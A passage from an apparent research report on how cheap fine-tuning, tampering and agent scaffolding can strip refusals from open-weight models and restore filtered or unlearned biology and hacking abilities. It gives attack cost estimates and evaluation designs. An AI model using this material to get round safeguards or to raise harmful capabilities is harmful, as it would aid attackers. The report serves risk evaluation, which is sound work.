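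Other training runs had different effects on length. *MiroThinker* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning made a research agent's runs substantially longer and its answers 8 to 10 percentage points more accurate. In *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), responses became steadily shorter while accuracy improved. *WebSeer* (2025) first trained a search agent on demonstrations, which raised its most common number of tool calls to ten from about three. Reinforcement learning then lowered it to between five and eight.

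Whether training makes an agent's runs longer or shorter seems to depend on the reward. *ASTRA* (2026) tested three rewards for agents that had to complete several subtasks. A reward based only on the share of subtasks completed made runs longer and longer until training collapsed. A reward based only on the number of subtasks completed per tool call made runs much shorter, and combining the two kept their length steady. Reinforcement learning therefore has no general tendency to make agents persistent, though someone who wants a persistent agent can choose a reward that favors long runs.

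Training can also teach an agent to pace itself. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* describes a method that varies the number of turns an agent may use during training. When a small model had only a quarter of the usual turns, its success rate on programming tasks was 34.0% before training, 29.2% after ordinary training and 38.1% after training with this method. With the full number of turns, the two trained versions scored about the same.

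In theory, a short training run could be enough to make an agent more persistent when tasks are short. If the agent has a 5% chance of giving up at each of 20 steps, and half of the attempts that reach the end succeed, then about 18% of all attempts succeed, and a group of 16 has a 96% chance of containing at least one success. The agent didn't give up in any successful attempt, so rewarding success also strengthens its tendency to continue. But if the task has 200 steps, only about one attempt in 28,000 reaches the end, so training that rewards only success has almost no successes to reinforce.

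Training an agent on short tasks first may not teach it to persist on long ones. In *Back to Basics*, practice on short episodes taught the web agent to stop early. The puzzle experiments by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, in which models had to learn to switch tools after a failure, also suggest that training may do nothing if the useful behavior is too rare at the start.

There is good evidence that agents often stop before they reach their limit and that they accomplish more when kept running. But no published experiment appears to show that a few hundred or a few thousand training episodes make an agent substantially more persistent on long tasks. The claim about persistence is therefore weaker than the claim about refusals, where several experiments directly measured the effect of small amounts of training. An attacker may not need the training, however, because a simple program can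 repeatedly prompt an agent to continue.

### Persistence that repeats a mistake

An agent can also fail by continuing with something that doesn't work. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents kept querying a failing source of information after judging its results useless. When the researchers doubled the budget and the agents knew how much they had left, the agents answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth and made about twice as many calls to the failing source, but their success rate didn't improve. In *OdysseyArena* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro Preview repeated invalid actions in 13 of the 47 failed runs examined, despite explicit feedback that the actions were invalid.

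Reinforcement learning can make this worse. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) studied models trained on problems that allow only one answer. In nearly 70% of the cases where such a model got a question wrong five times in a row, it gave the same wrong answer every time. This fits the finding by Yue and colleagues that reinforcement learning makes a model's usual solutions more common and its rarer ones less common. An agent needs those rarer solutions when its usual approach has failed.

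Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, found both too little and too much persistence in versions of the same model. They trained it on 59,407 demonstrations of command-line work, cut off at different lengths, and gave each version eight attempts at every test task.

| Demonstrations cut off at | Successful attempts, all tasks | Repairing a failed software build | Writing a program to collect data from a website |
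|---|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 tokens | 78 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| About 8,000 tokens | 97 | 3 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| About 12,000 tokens | 111 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| About 16,000 tokens | 110 | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The build always fails at first, so an agent can succeed only by recovering from an error. The longest demonstrations helped most on this task. On the website task, the agent trained on those demonstrations often wrote a working program, noticed a small formatting problem and then broke the program trying to fix it. In one failed run, it made the same wrong diagnosis several times. The counts for single tasks are small, and longer demonstrations also contain more to learn from, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of persistence. But the DeepSeek agent in Kang and colleagues' experiment had similar trouble. In one run, after many requests to keep working, it wrote the same sentence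 over and over while its score stayed flat.

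## What a small training run does not supply: missing knowledge and hard skills

An agent that accepts a harmful task and keeps working on it can still fail because it lacks the knowledge or skill. According to the claim, a small amount of further training changes this very little. One way to check is to train a model toward harm with far more effort than most attackers could manage, and see how much more it can do. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b in 2025, before publishing the model's weights.

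### OpenAI's attack on its own model

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) introduced *malicious fine-tuning* to estimate what an attacker could achieve with an open-weight model. The developer trains its own model to be as capable as possible in a dangerous field. Developers had usually estimated the danger of a release by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues point out that refusal rates describe only the released version, which an attacker can change.

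They assumed a strong attacker with expertise in machine learning, the means to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the resources to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They trained the model with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system. The run was large, and they published only a general description of it, without the number of episodes. The study therefore can't show how little training is enough, but it can show what a lot of training fails to add. A small run of the same kind would presumably add even less.

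In the first of three experiments, further reinforcement learning reduced the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly 0%, while its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, stayed about the same. Cheaper experiments by Lermen, Russinovich and their colleagues had similar results. The other two experiments were attempts to improve the model's abilities in biology and hacking.

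For biology, Wallace and colleagues trained the model to search the web and gave it specialist data, some of which a novice could not have assembled. Its scores rose substantially on many tests. They attribute most of the improvement to web browsing and to the model no longer refusing requests, and some to greater ability in biology.

The individual tests help to separate these causes. One asks for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score about 20% on it. The released model scored 0 because it refused every question, so its score did not measure what it knew. After training it did better than the experts, and much of that gain probably came from knowledge that the model already had or could look up.

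The model seldom refused questions on the other three tests, which cover unwritten laboratory know-how and finding mistakes in experimental procedures, so removing refusals can't explain much of any improvement there. The model remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes, even though the team had created training data specifically for this weakness. On a multiple-choice test of laboratory know-how, the score did not rise when the researchers had many copies of the model answer each question and took the most common answer. If the errors had been random, this voting would have removed many of them, so the model was probably missing something consistently.

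The browsing result makes it harder to separate disposition from ability. Training taught gpt-oss to use the web better, and the web then supplied some of the knowledge, so the model didn't need to have it in its weights. An attacker wouldn't care where the knowledge came from, but a tester who wants to find out what the model itself knows should run the test with and without the browser.

After all this, the model was roughly as capable in biology as OpenAI's o3, a closed model from the same year. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of the four tests and lower on the other three.

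### Hacking practice that taught little

The hacking experiment used capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent breaks into a flawed system to retrieve a hidden string of text, the "flag". The researchers trained the model on 264 challenges, many of them from high-school and college competitions, and kept the professional ones for testing. They also tested it on five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent carries out a sequence of attacks. They rated four of the ranges easy and one medium.

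On the professional challenges, the trained model did slightly better than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. On the ranges, every model, including o3, scored 0% unless it received hints. Training the model to imitate successful runs by a stronger internal OpenAI model did not help, and having it choose among several possible next steps helped very little.

The researchers' scoring may hide some improvement on the challenges. They calculated their margins of error for success within 12 attempts, so they presumably also counted a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mainly raises success on the first attempt and adds less when a model can try many times. The trained model might therefore have become more reliable without solving more challenges within 12 attempts. However, this can't explain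 the scores of zero on the ranges.

Wallace and colleagues also estimated how far repeated attempts alone could take the model. They fitted a version of the earlier formula for repeated attempts to its results:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

The added exponent α accounts for the similarity between attempts by the same model. If α were 0.5, for instance, 400 attempts would count as only 20 independent ones. gpt-oss would need an estimated 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them.

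Taken at face value, this estimate means the model could already solve most of the challenges occasionally, which is when reinforcement learning ought to help. But the estimate extrapolates from far fewer attempts, and the researchers call it naive. The model also trained on easier challenges, so its rare successes on the professional ones were never rewarded. Training could have helped with those only if something the model learned from the easier challenges carried over.

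### Why the hacking result cuts both ways

The original gpt-oss never refused any of the hacking tests, so further training could not make it more willing to attempt them. An expensive training run achieved very little, as one would expect if further training mainly changes dispositions. In the simple model of success, the share of tasks attempted was already 100%, so any gain had to come from persistence or ability.

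For the same reason, the experiment doesn't test what happens when a *skilled* agent refuses, so it doesn't show that malicious fine-tuning is harmless in hacking generally.

The result also counts against the claim because many of the model's failures looked like a lack of persistence. The model gave up too soon and guessed, and it abandoned promising approaches. If a little training were enough to make an agent persistent, a lot of training on exactly this sort of task should have stopped these habits and raised the scores.

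Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised that more reinforcement learning made little difference, because gpt-oss had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning for general work as an agent. If they are right, most of the easy gains in persistence came during ordinary development. An attacker would then gain little by training a finished product further, but might gain a lot by starting from a model with less agent training.

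The researchers list the model's problems without counting them, so training may have reduced the early stopping while other problems kept the scores down. Several of those problems involve skill as well as habit, such as misjudging how long commands would take, struggling with the format of its tools and making poor use of hints. An agent with those weaknesses will often fail however long it keeps working.

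Rewarding success is also a crude way to teach persistence, as the earlier arithmetic about long tasks suggests. Kang and colleagues got their agents to continue by having software prompt them to, and some then achieved much more. Wallace and colleagues don't report trying this, and they acknowledge that the software around their agent was basic. So even after training, gpt-oss may have stopped early on some tasks that it would have completed with better software. This possibility weakens the claim about training, but it shouldn't reassure anyone worried about attackers.

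The study is also more than a year old. The zeros on the ranges come from mid-2025 models, and open-weight models have since become much better at hacking. The DeepSeek and MiMo agents in Kang and colleagues' experiment ran code of their choice in several exercises. If a model that skilled still stops early, making it more persistent could matter far more than it did for gpt-oss.

It would therefore be useful to repeat OpenAI's study on a newer model. AISI calls worst-case tests that include adversarial fine-tuning a crucial step before an open-weight release, but nobody appears to have published a later study with all three of OpenAI's experiments. Outside testers do sometimes get closed models without safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants of OpenAI's latest flagship that differed only in their safeguards, including an unreleased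 one with no biological safeguards either in the model or around it. Testing that variant corresponds to OpenAI's first experiment, the removal of refusals, and involved no further training to make the model better at biology.

### Models that never learned the material

With an ordinary model like gpt-oss, nobody knows for certain which knowledge is missing. Data filtering provides a cleaner test. The developer removes documents on a dangerous subject before training, so the model has little chance to learn it. Researchers can then try to teach it the missing ability and measure how much training that takes.

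In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. For some models, they first removed documents containing terms associated with biological threats. Their strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of all documents. They then tested the models on fairly harmless biology questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

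A model can beat chance on these multiple-choice questions without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. The researchers therefore also used a stricter version, in which the model never sees the list of options and they measure the probability it assigns to each answer. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, but they kept their general knowledge.

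The researchers then compared filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add after training to disrupt a model's internal processing whenever a harmful subject comes up. Before any tampering, circuit breaking suppressed the biology answers about as well as filtering did. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid the circuit breaking and restored the model's scores on the biology questions, but the same training did not raise the filtered models' scores.

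This result clearly shows the difference between hidden and missing knowledge. The encyclopedia text wasn't chosen to teach the subject, so the models with circuit breaking must have already had the knowledge, while the filtered models had none to recover. A developer could run the same check on a model whose low score is hard to interpret. If a short round of harmless training raises the score, the model probably already had some of the ability. If the score doesn't change, that is some evidence that the ability is missing. However, Greenblatt and colleagues found that harmless training can also fail to unlock an ability that a model does have.

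O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models directly on scientific text about biological threats to teach them what they had missed. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes the same figures as the amount of training it takes to recover the lost performance, so "resisted" here means that the models relearned the subject slowly.

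That is far more training than it takes to remove refusals, but it is equal to only about 0.06% of the text the models had originally trained on. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run would take about ten hours on a single high-end chip and cost around $50. O'Brien and colleagues similarly note that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning has the equipment and expertise to run several thousand at little additional cost.

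They expect the data to be the greater obstacle. They used a collection of papers and questions whose creators say their datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Truly dangerous material would be harder to find and take more expertise to select. So most of the cost of restoring missing knowledge may come from obtaining the data, which a count of training steps or episodes doesn't include.

Test scores can rise without a model acquiring knowledge. The researchers also wrote documents full of deliberately false biology, hoping to make the models harder to retrain, but training on them often raised the filtered models' scores. If the documents were false as intended, they can't have taught the models the true answers. The researchers suspect that the models had become familiar enough with the subject to exploit clues in the questions. Some of the apparent recovery after training on real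 papers may have the same cause.

### Knowledge that a model can look up

Filtering removes facts, but a model may still be able to use those facts when somebody supplies them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract. Evidently they could still read a scientific text and draw the right conclusion from it.

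This matters more for agents than for chatbots, because a filtered agent might find the missing material by searching during a task, with no further training. The researchers point out that if the material is that easy to find, a person could find it without the model, so the model adds little danger. That reply is fair for a single fact, but weaker for a task that requires finding and combining fifty facts, which an agent might do much faster than a person.

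Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model reduced its ability to use the abstracts. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text.

Filtering also seems to work much better on knowledge than on dispositions. Other researchers who removed toxic and harmful text from training data found that the resulting models were sometimes *easier* to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests needs no precise knowledge and can arise from almost anything. This hypothesis fits the evidence on further training, since training on one prompt can make a model compliant but can't teach it virology.

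These experiments are limited because the models only answered single questions, had no training as assistants or agents, and were much less capable than the best models of their size. The attacks also used text rather than rewards. In theory, rewards alone should work far worse, because the training runs in the earlier calculation conveyed a few hundred bits of information about success, which is less than a single page of English holds.

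### Protein models: an $80 repair

Biology also has specialized models that work with proteins instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to fill in missing amino acids much as a language model learns to predict words. Scientists use these models to predict, for instance, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish the weights, and some have left viruses out of the training data as a precaution.

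Maiwald and colleagues tested this precaution by training models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in their training data. The filtered models were worse at predictions about viral proteins and about as good on others. The gap widened with size because the unfiltered models improved faster. On predictions about mutations in viral proteins, the filtered models gained only about 36% as much from the increase in size as the unfiltered ones. Much of the drop in performance came from one family, the retroviruses, so the filter didn't protect equally against all viruses.

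The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that training the filtered models on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one chip and cost between $47 and $79. The paper describes filtering as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

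The computing needed to repair a model rose faster than model size. The largest model was 20 times as large as the 150-million-parameter model and took roughly 30 to 80 times as much computing to repair. If this trend continued, filtering would protect very large models better. But the trend is a poor basis for predictions about agents, because even the largest of these models is about a thousandth the size of Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight language models, and processes a different kind of data.

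This experiment shows that a cheap training run can add knowledge to a model as well as bring out what is already there. These models had never seen the viral proteins, and a run costing less than $80 supplied the missing knowledge. This worked because the researchers had the data the models lacked. A run of the same price that only gave the models feedback on whether each attempt was right would have taught them much less.

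### Kimi K3.1 Pro: removing the hacking data

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, tried a partial version of data removal on a far more capable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of Kimi K3 given much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company noticed that the model kept getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws as this training grew, though nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning.

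Before the open-weight release, Moonshot removed the security data from both places and kept the ordinary programming tasks. It then compared the released model with a version trained with the security data, using its own test of recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. In each task, an agent gets the source code, the program and a short hint, and has to make the program run code the attacker chooses. The version trained with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model solved 81%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also reports that the older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

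Removing the security data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it is still a very capable hacking agent. About 48 of the 57 percentage points gained since Kimi K3 remained without that data, so most of the gain seems to have come from general training in programming and agent work. That training may have taught the model skills that transfer to hacking, made it more persistent, or both, and the scores don't show which. Either way, there was a lot of it, so this isn't an example of a small run unlocking a hidden ability.

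The comparison also doesn't test a model that lacks security knowledge, because K3.1 Pro started from the finished Kimi K3. Removing data from the later training stages couldn't erase what Kimi K3 had already learned. *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, applied its filter to all of its models' training data.

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether someone with Kimi K3's weights, which Moonshot promised by November 4, 2026, could train the lost ability back into the model. It may be fairly easy. A model that solves a task in 20% of attempts will fail three attempts in a row about half the time, so the model may sometimes be able to do many of the tasks counted as failures. Nearly every group of 16 attempts at such a task would include a success to reinforce. But if the lost tasks depend on specific facts that Kimi K3 never learned, someone would have to supply those facts as well. Giving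 the released model a few hundred attempts at each task it failed could distinguish the two cases.

| Models | What the developer removed | Effect of the removal | Further training that restored the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters | Text on biological threats, from all training data | Scores at chance on the stricter test | About 305 million tokens of text, roughly $50 of computing |
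| Maiwald and colleagues, up to 3 billion parameters | Viral proteins, from all training data | Worse predictions about viral proteins | Up to 20 hours on one chip, $79 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Security data, from later training only | 90.5% to 81% on Moonshot's test | No published test |

### The claim that survives

Demonstrations on harmless subjects can also add harmful ability. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, report that training an open-weight model on a stronger model's harmless answers closed about 40% of the gap between the two models on harmful chemistry tasks. Others had already removed the open-weight model's refusals, so greater willingness to answer can't explain the gain.

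A modest amount of fine-tuning can improve a model's ability as well as change its disposition. OpenAI tried to teach gpt-oss hacking from a stronger model's successful runs and saw no improvement, so demonstrations don't always help. But a tester who doesn't know what a small training run contained can't assume that it left the model's ability unchanged.

If a model already has the knowledge for a harmful task and sometimes succeeds at it, a fairly small amount of reinforcement learning can probably make it do the task much more often. The evidence for this is good when the obstacle is that the model refuses. It is weak when the obstacle is that the model stops early, and OpenAI's hacking experiment is some evidence against the claim in that case. A small run with rewards alone is unlikely to teach a model facts it has never learned and can't look up, or a skill at which it almost never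 succeeds. Someone who has the missing facts, or good demonstrations of the skill, may be able to supply them for very little money.

The danger implied by this narrower claim depends on what a model can do before anyone tampers with it. In mid-2025, gpt-oss had so little hacking skill that there was hardly any to bring out. Kimi K3.1 Pro gained a great deal of hacking skill as a by-product of learning to program, and its developer tried to remove some of it, but most remained.

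## What a test of the unmodified model can and cannot show

Anyone deciding whether a model is safe to publish usually has a test score for the model exactly as its developer would release it. The argument against relying on a low score runs as follows:

1. A test of the unmodified model measures its ability and its dispositions together.
2. Cheap training can change the dispositions.
3. Some users will do that training.
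4. Therefore, a low score does not show that the risk is low.

A low-scoring model may still be harmless, but the score alone doesn't establish that. This limit applies only to low scores, because an unmodified agent that breaks into a practice network has shown that it can do so without further training.

### How far each premise holds

In the simple model of success, the success rate is willingness times persistence times ability, so a test measures ability and dispositions together. A model seldom refuses or abandons a short multiple-choice quiz, so its score there mostly reflects ability. On long hacking tasks, though, dispositions can account for most of the result.

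A short calculation shows how weak the evidence from a zero can be. The invented able and unable models, which succeed at 1.5% and 0.03% of tasks, would score zero on a test of forty tasks with these probabilities:

0.985⁴⁰ ≈ 55% and 0.9997⁴⁰ ≈ 99%

Suppose a tester thinks before the test that a model is equally likely to be the able model or the unable one. After a score of zero, the chance that it is the able one is still 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.99), or about 36%. If the tester instead runs the same tasks on a helpful-only version that attempts 95% of them but gives up as often as before, the able model will score zero only 0.2% of the time, compared with 89% for the unable one. A zero is then much stronger evidence, reducing the chance that the model is able to about a quarter of one percent.

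One real case comes from Anthropic's tests of whether a model can run an online influence campaign by itself. In July 2026, the released version of Claude Opus 5 refused, and the refusals alone could not show whether it had the ability. Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version was well below the ability needed. In September, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called this result inconclusive, partly because the campaign's targets were simulated.

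There is good evidence that cheap training can change a model's refusals, but only weak evidence that it can change its persistence. Most of this evidence also comes from models much smaller than the largest now available. Moonshot describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a 3-trillion-parameter-class model, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). At one byte per weight, its weights alone would take up about three terabytes of memory. The $20 cost of an attack on a small model is therefore a poor guide to the cost of the same attack on Kimi K3.1 Pro.

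Some users do remove refusals. The two studies of modified hacking agents discussed earlier used versions that other people had already made and published. Only one person needs to do this for others to get the modified model, because anyone can redistribute an open-weight model, as Hadley notes in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026). Training an agent to attack networks is harder because it requires practice targets, an automatic scorer and enough computing power for long episodes. Fewer people will do it, but they can share the result just as easily.

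The argument is therefore strong when a model refuses and its weights are public, and weaker when the model fails mainly because it gives up early. If the model lacks the skill, its low score is accurate, but a test of the unmodified model can't show by itself that the skill is missing.

### Tampering with a model to test it

If users can change a model after its release, testers can change it beforehand to see what happens. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares this to designing a building to withstand several times its expected load. Searching for dangerous prompts gives only a lower bound on the worst a model can do, because there are far more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the universe, and nobody can try them all.

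The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which answered 70% of a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that could be misused correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing. They applied eight methods of *unlearning*, which is further training intended to remove one subject from a finished model without affecting its other knowledge. They saved eight versions from each method and added one published model, for a total of 65.

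They attacked every version in eleven ways. In five, they searched for prompts that would bring the knowledge back. In the other six, they tampered with the model by altering its internal activity, deleting some of its weights or fine-tuning it. The table gives the biology scores for the original model and four of the unlearned ones. The last column gives a conversation score, which shows how much the unlearning damaged the model in general.

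| Version | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

A tester who used only prompts would have concluded that most of the knowledge was gone. But fine-tuning with no more than 128 examples and 16 training steps restored over 30 percentage points for every method that had left the model generally usable. For six of the eight methods, a single step restored more than 25 points. Only tamper attack resistance resisted the fine-tuning well, and it left a model that could barely write fluently.

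Sixteen steps are very unlikely to have taught the models the subject, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models took up to 10,000 steps to learn it. Unlearning, like circuit breaking, had mainly stopped the models from showing knowledge they still had.

Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering could help testers anticipate prompt attacks that nobody has invented yet. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks. AISI then tried its own attack, which the researchers defending the models had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. A score after fine-tuning is therefore a fairly cautious estimate of what prompts could achieve.

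Tampering added less to predictions of *how* badly a particular model would fail. The researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted the worst result of a prompt attack from the results of other attacks. Adding the tampering results raised the correlation between its predictions and the actual results from 0.77 to 0.83. All 65 models also derive from one original, and most are successive versions from the same eight training runs, so they are less varied than one would expect of 65 models.

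These results concern single answers from an 8-billion-parameter model that was fine-tuned on text rather than with rewards. They are good evidence that testers should tamper with models, but they don't show that 16 steps would bring out a hacking agent's hidden skill.

### What developers already do

Developers can fairly object that they don't rely on the unmodified model. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 in automated biology tests, expert red-teaming and trials with human participants. In June 2026, it also judged its earlier model Mythos 5 by what it could do without safeguards, and concluded that without them the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

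A low score from a helpful-only version of a model could partly reflect how the developer made that version. The one Anthropic used for Mythos 5.1 came from an earlier point in training, and it still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks, though the company doesn't think this affected its conclusions. Expert reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 made overconfident plans and presented guesses as figures, and Anthropic says these faults may be worse in the helpful-only version.

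Removing refusals changes only the model's willingness to do a task. It doesn't give the model practice at the task or teach it to keep going. Anthropic's account of its biology tests describes extended reasoning, web search and research tools, but no training on the tasks.

Some policies promise more than a test of the unmodified model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one company's framework, which includes "fine-tuning the model to improve performance on the capability being evaluated" and says that the effort should match the resources of likely attackers. The reviewers wanted the company to specify how much computing it would use for fine-tuning. Without that figure, either ten minutes or ten weeks of fine-tuning would satisfy the policy.

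| Test | Version tested | Did refusals get in the way? | Further training for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1, several biology tests | Earlier helpful-only version | Occasionally | None described |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | As published | Rarely | None |
| AISI and its US counterpart, Kimi K3, hacking | As hosted, before the weights were public | No | None described |
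| OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b, biology and hacking | Trained by OpenAI toward harm | No | Extensive |

The objection holds against part of the argument. Developers who use helpful-only versions avoid mistaking a refusal for an inability, but of these four, only OpenAI's 2025 study of gpt-oss also tried to find out what an attacker could add by training.

For a closed model with guarded access, that omission may be reasonable. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement as for version 5.1, with strong safeguards on Fable and access to Mythos by application only. Testing Fable with all its safeguards running is the right way to find out what a member of the public can do with it today. Testing a retrained version would overstate the danger, because ordinary customers can't retrain Fable.

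That answer holds only while the safeguards work. A thief might copy the weights, a company might sell fine-tuning as a service, as Google did for Gemini 2.0 Flash, or somebody might find a prompt that gets past the filters. Che and colleagues' results suggest that a fine-tuned score is a cautious estimate of what undiscovered prompts could bring out. The developer of a closed model therefore needs one score with safeguards, for its current users, and another without them, for when they fail. Once a model's weights are public, only the score without safeguards is a sound basis for judging misuse.

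### The test of Kimi K3

In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3. They published their preliminary assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), on July 23, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before it planned to release the weights.

One test was ExploitBench, the set of 41 exercises that Kang and colleagues also used. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2%, while an unnamed group of top US models averaged 76.2%. The other test was The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

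| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| Exercises in which the agent ran code of its choice | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Steps completed in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 on average |
| Attempts that completed The Last Ones | Not stated | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

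The institutes switched off the US models' system-level safeguards to reduce refusals, and K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The comparison is therefore reasonably fair, because the models would all attempt the attacks. But it doesn't compare the models as the public gets them, because the US companies keep those safeguards on for ordinary customers.

The assessment gives no sign that anyone fine-tuned K3. The weights weren't public, so the institutes would have needed Moonshot's help to do so. K3's hosting arrangements had already limited them to a selection of tests. Moonshot later released the weights under a custom license, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports. But the lack of public weights may not fully explain the absence of fine-tuning. CAISI published no results for a fine-tuned version of Moonshot's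 earlier model Kimi K2 Thinking when it evaluated that model in November 2025, although the weights were already public.

The objection that the gap may be small when a model doesn't refuse is strong here. K3 was already trying, so a helpful-only version would probably have scored about the same. AISI found much the same with other open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but a few repeated attempts got past this. OpenAI's costly attempt to make gpt-oss better at hacking achieved very little, which is also consistent with a small gap.

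When Kang and colleagues had software tell DeepSeek-V4-Flash to keep working, its average rose from 19% to 31% of the possible results. If the two scores are comparable, this one software change brought the model to about K3's level. K3's score of zero out of 41 might also change, as the zeros did for both models in Kang and colleagues' study under their best method. The assessment doesn't describe what happened when K3 tried to stop.

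Despite its low average, K3 completed the attack on the simulated network in one of ten attempts. This shows that it can sometimes carry out such an attack without help once it has initial access, although the network was undefended and its builders had put in a route for the attacker. One success in ten is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. If the rate is 10%, a group of 16 attempts has an 81% chance of including a success. If the threshold from the puzzle world applies, K3 would then need about 43 groups, or 690 attempts, for a 50% chance of learning. AISI estimates that an attempt of this length costs $46 with GLM-5.2, so 690 attempts would cost about $32,000, plus the cost of adjusting the weights. A testing institute could afford to find out whether the threshold applies to large agents, but it would need several networks, because a model trained on just one might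 learn little more than the route through it.

Further training could also get a higher score out of K3's weights than the July one. Moonshot turned K3 into K3.1 Pro, a far better hacking agent. That took a great deal of reinforcement learning, but it shows that a low score for published weights can become out of date without anyone training a new model from scratch.

This makes Moonshot's stated goal difficult to verify. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* quotes the company as saying it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Scores for K3.1 Pro as released can't establish that Moonshot met this goal, because the goal concerns what other people could do with the weights.

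### Better tools and more computing time

Another objection is that training may be the wrong thing to worry about, because better software and more computing time could raise an agent's score more than training does. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that this may well be true for persistence at present.

AISI says its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro probably underestimated these models slightly, because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance. Testers first gave models 2.5 million tokens per attempt on a set of short hacking tasks. When they allowed 50 million tokens and used a larger set of tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models as before. This supports the comparison between models but doesn't show how dangerous they are in absolute terms, since a larger allowance could have helped all of them.

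The objection is a good reason to test more than training, but it doesn't make the low score more reliable. If an attacker can also improve an agent with a better program or a bigger budget, there are more ways for the original score to be too low. To measure the effect of training, testers have to give the untrained version the same software, time limit and reminders to continue as the trained one. Otherwise they will credit training with an improvement that a small change to the software could have produced.

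### A curve instead of a single score

A more informative evaluation would report three kinds of score: for the unmodified model, for a helpful-only version, and for versions trained on the dangerous task with increasing budgets. If S(B) is the success rate after training with budget B, the total improvement over the unmodified model splits into two parts:

S(B) − S(unmodified) = [S(helpful-only) − S(unmodified)] + [S(B) − S(helpful-only)]

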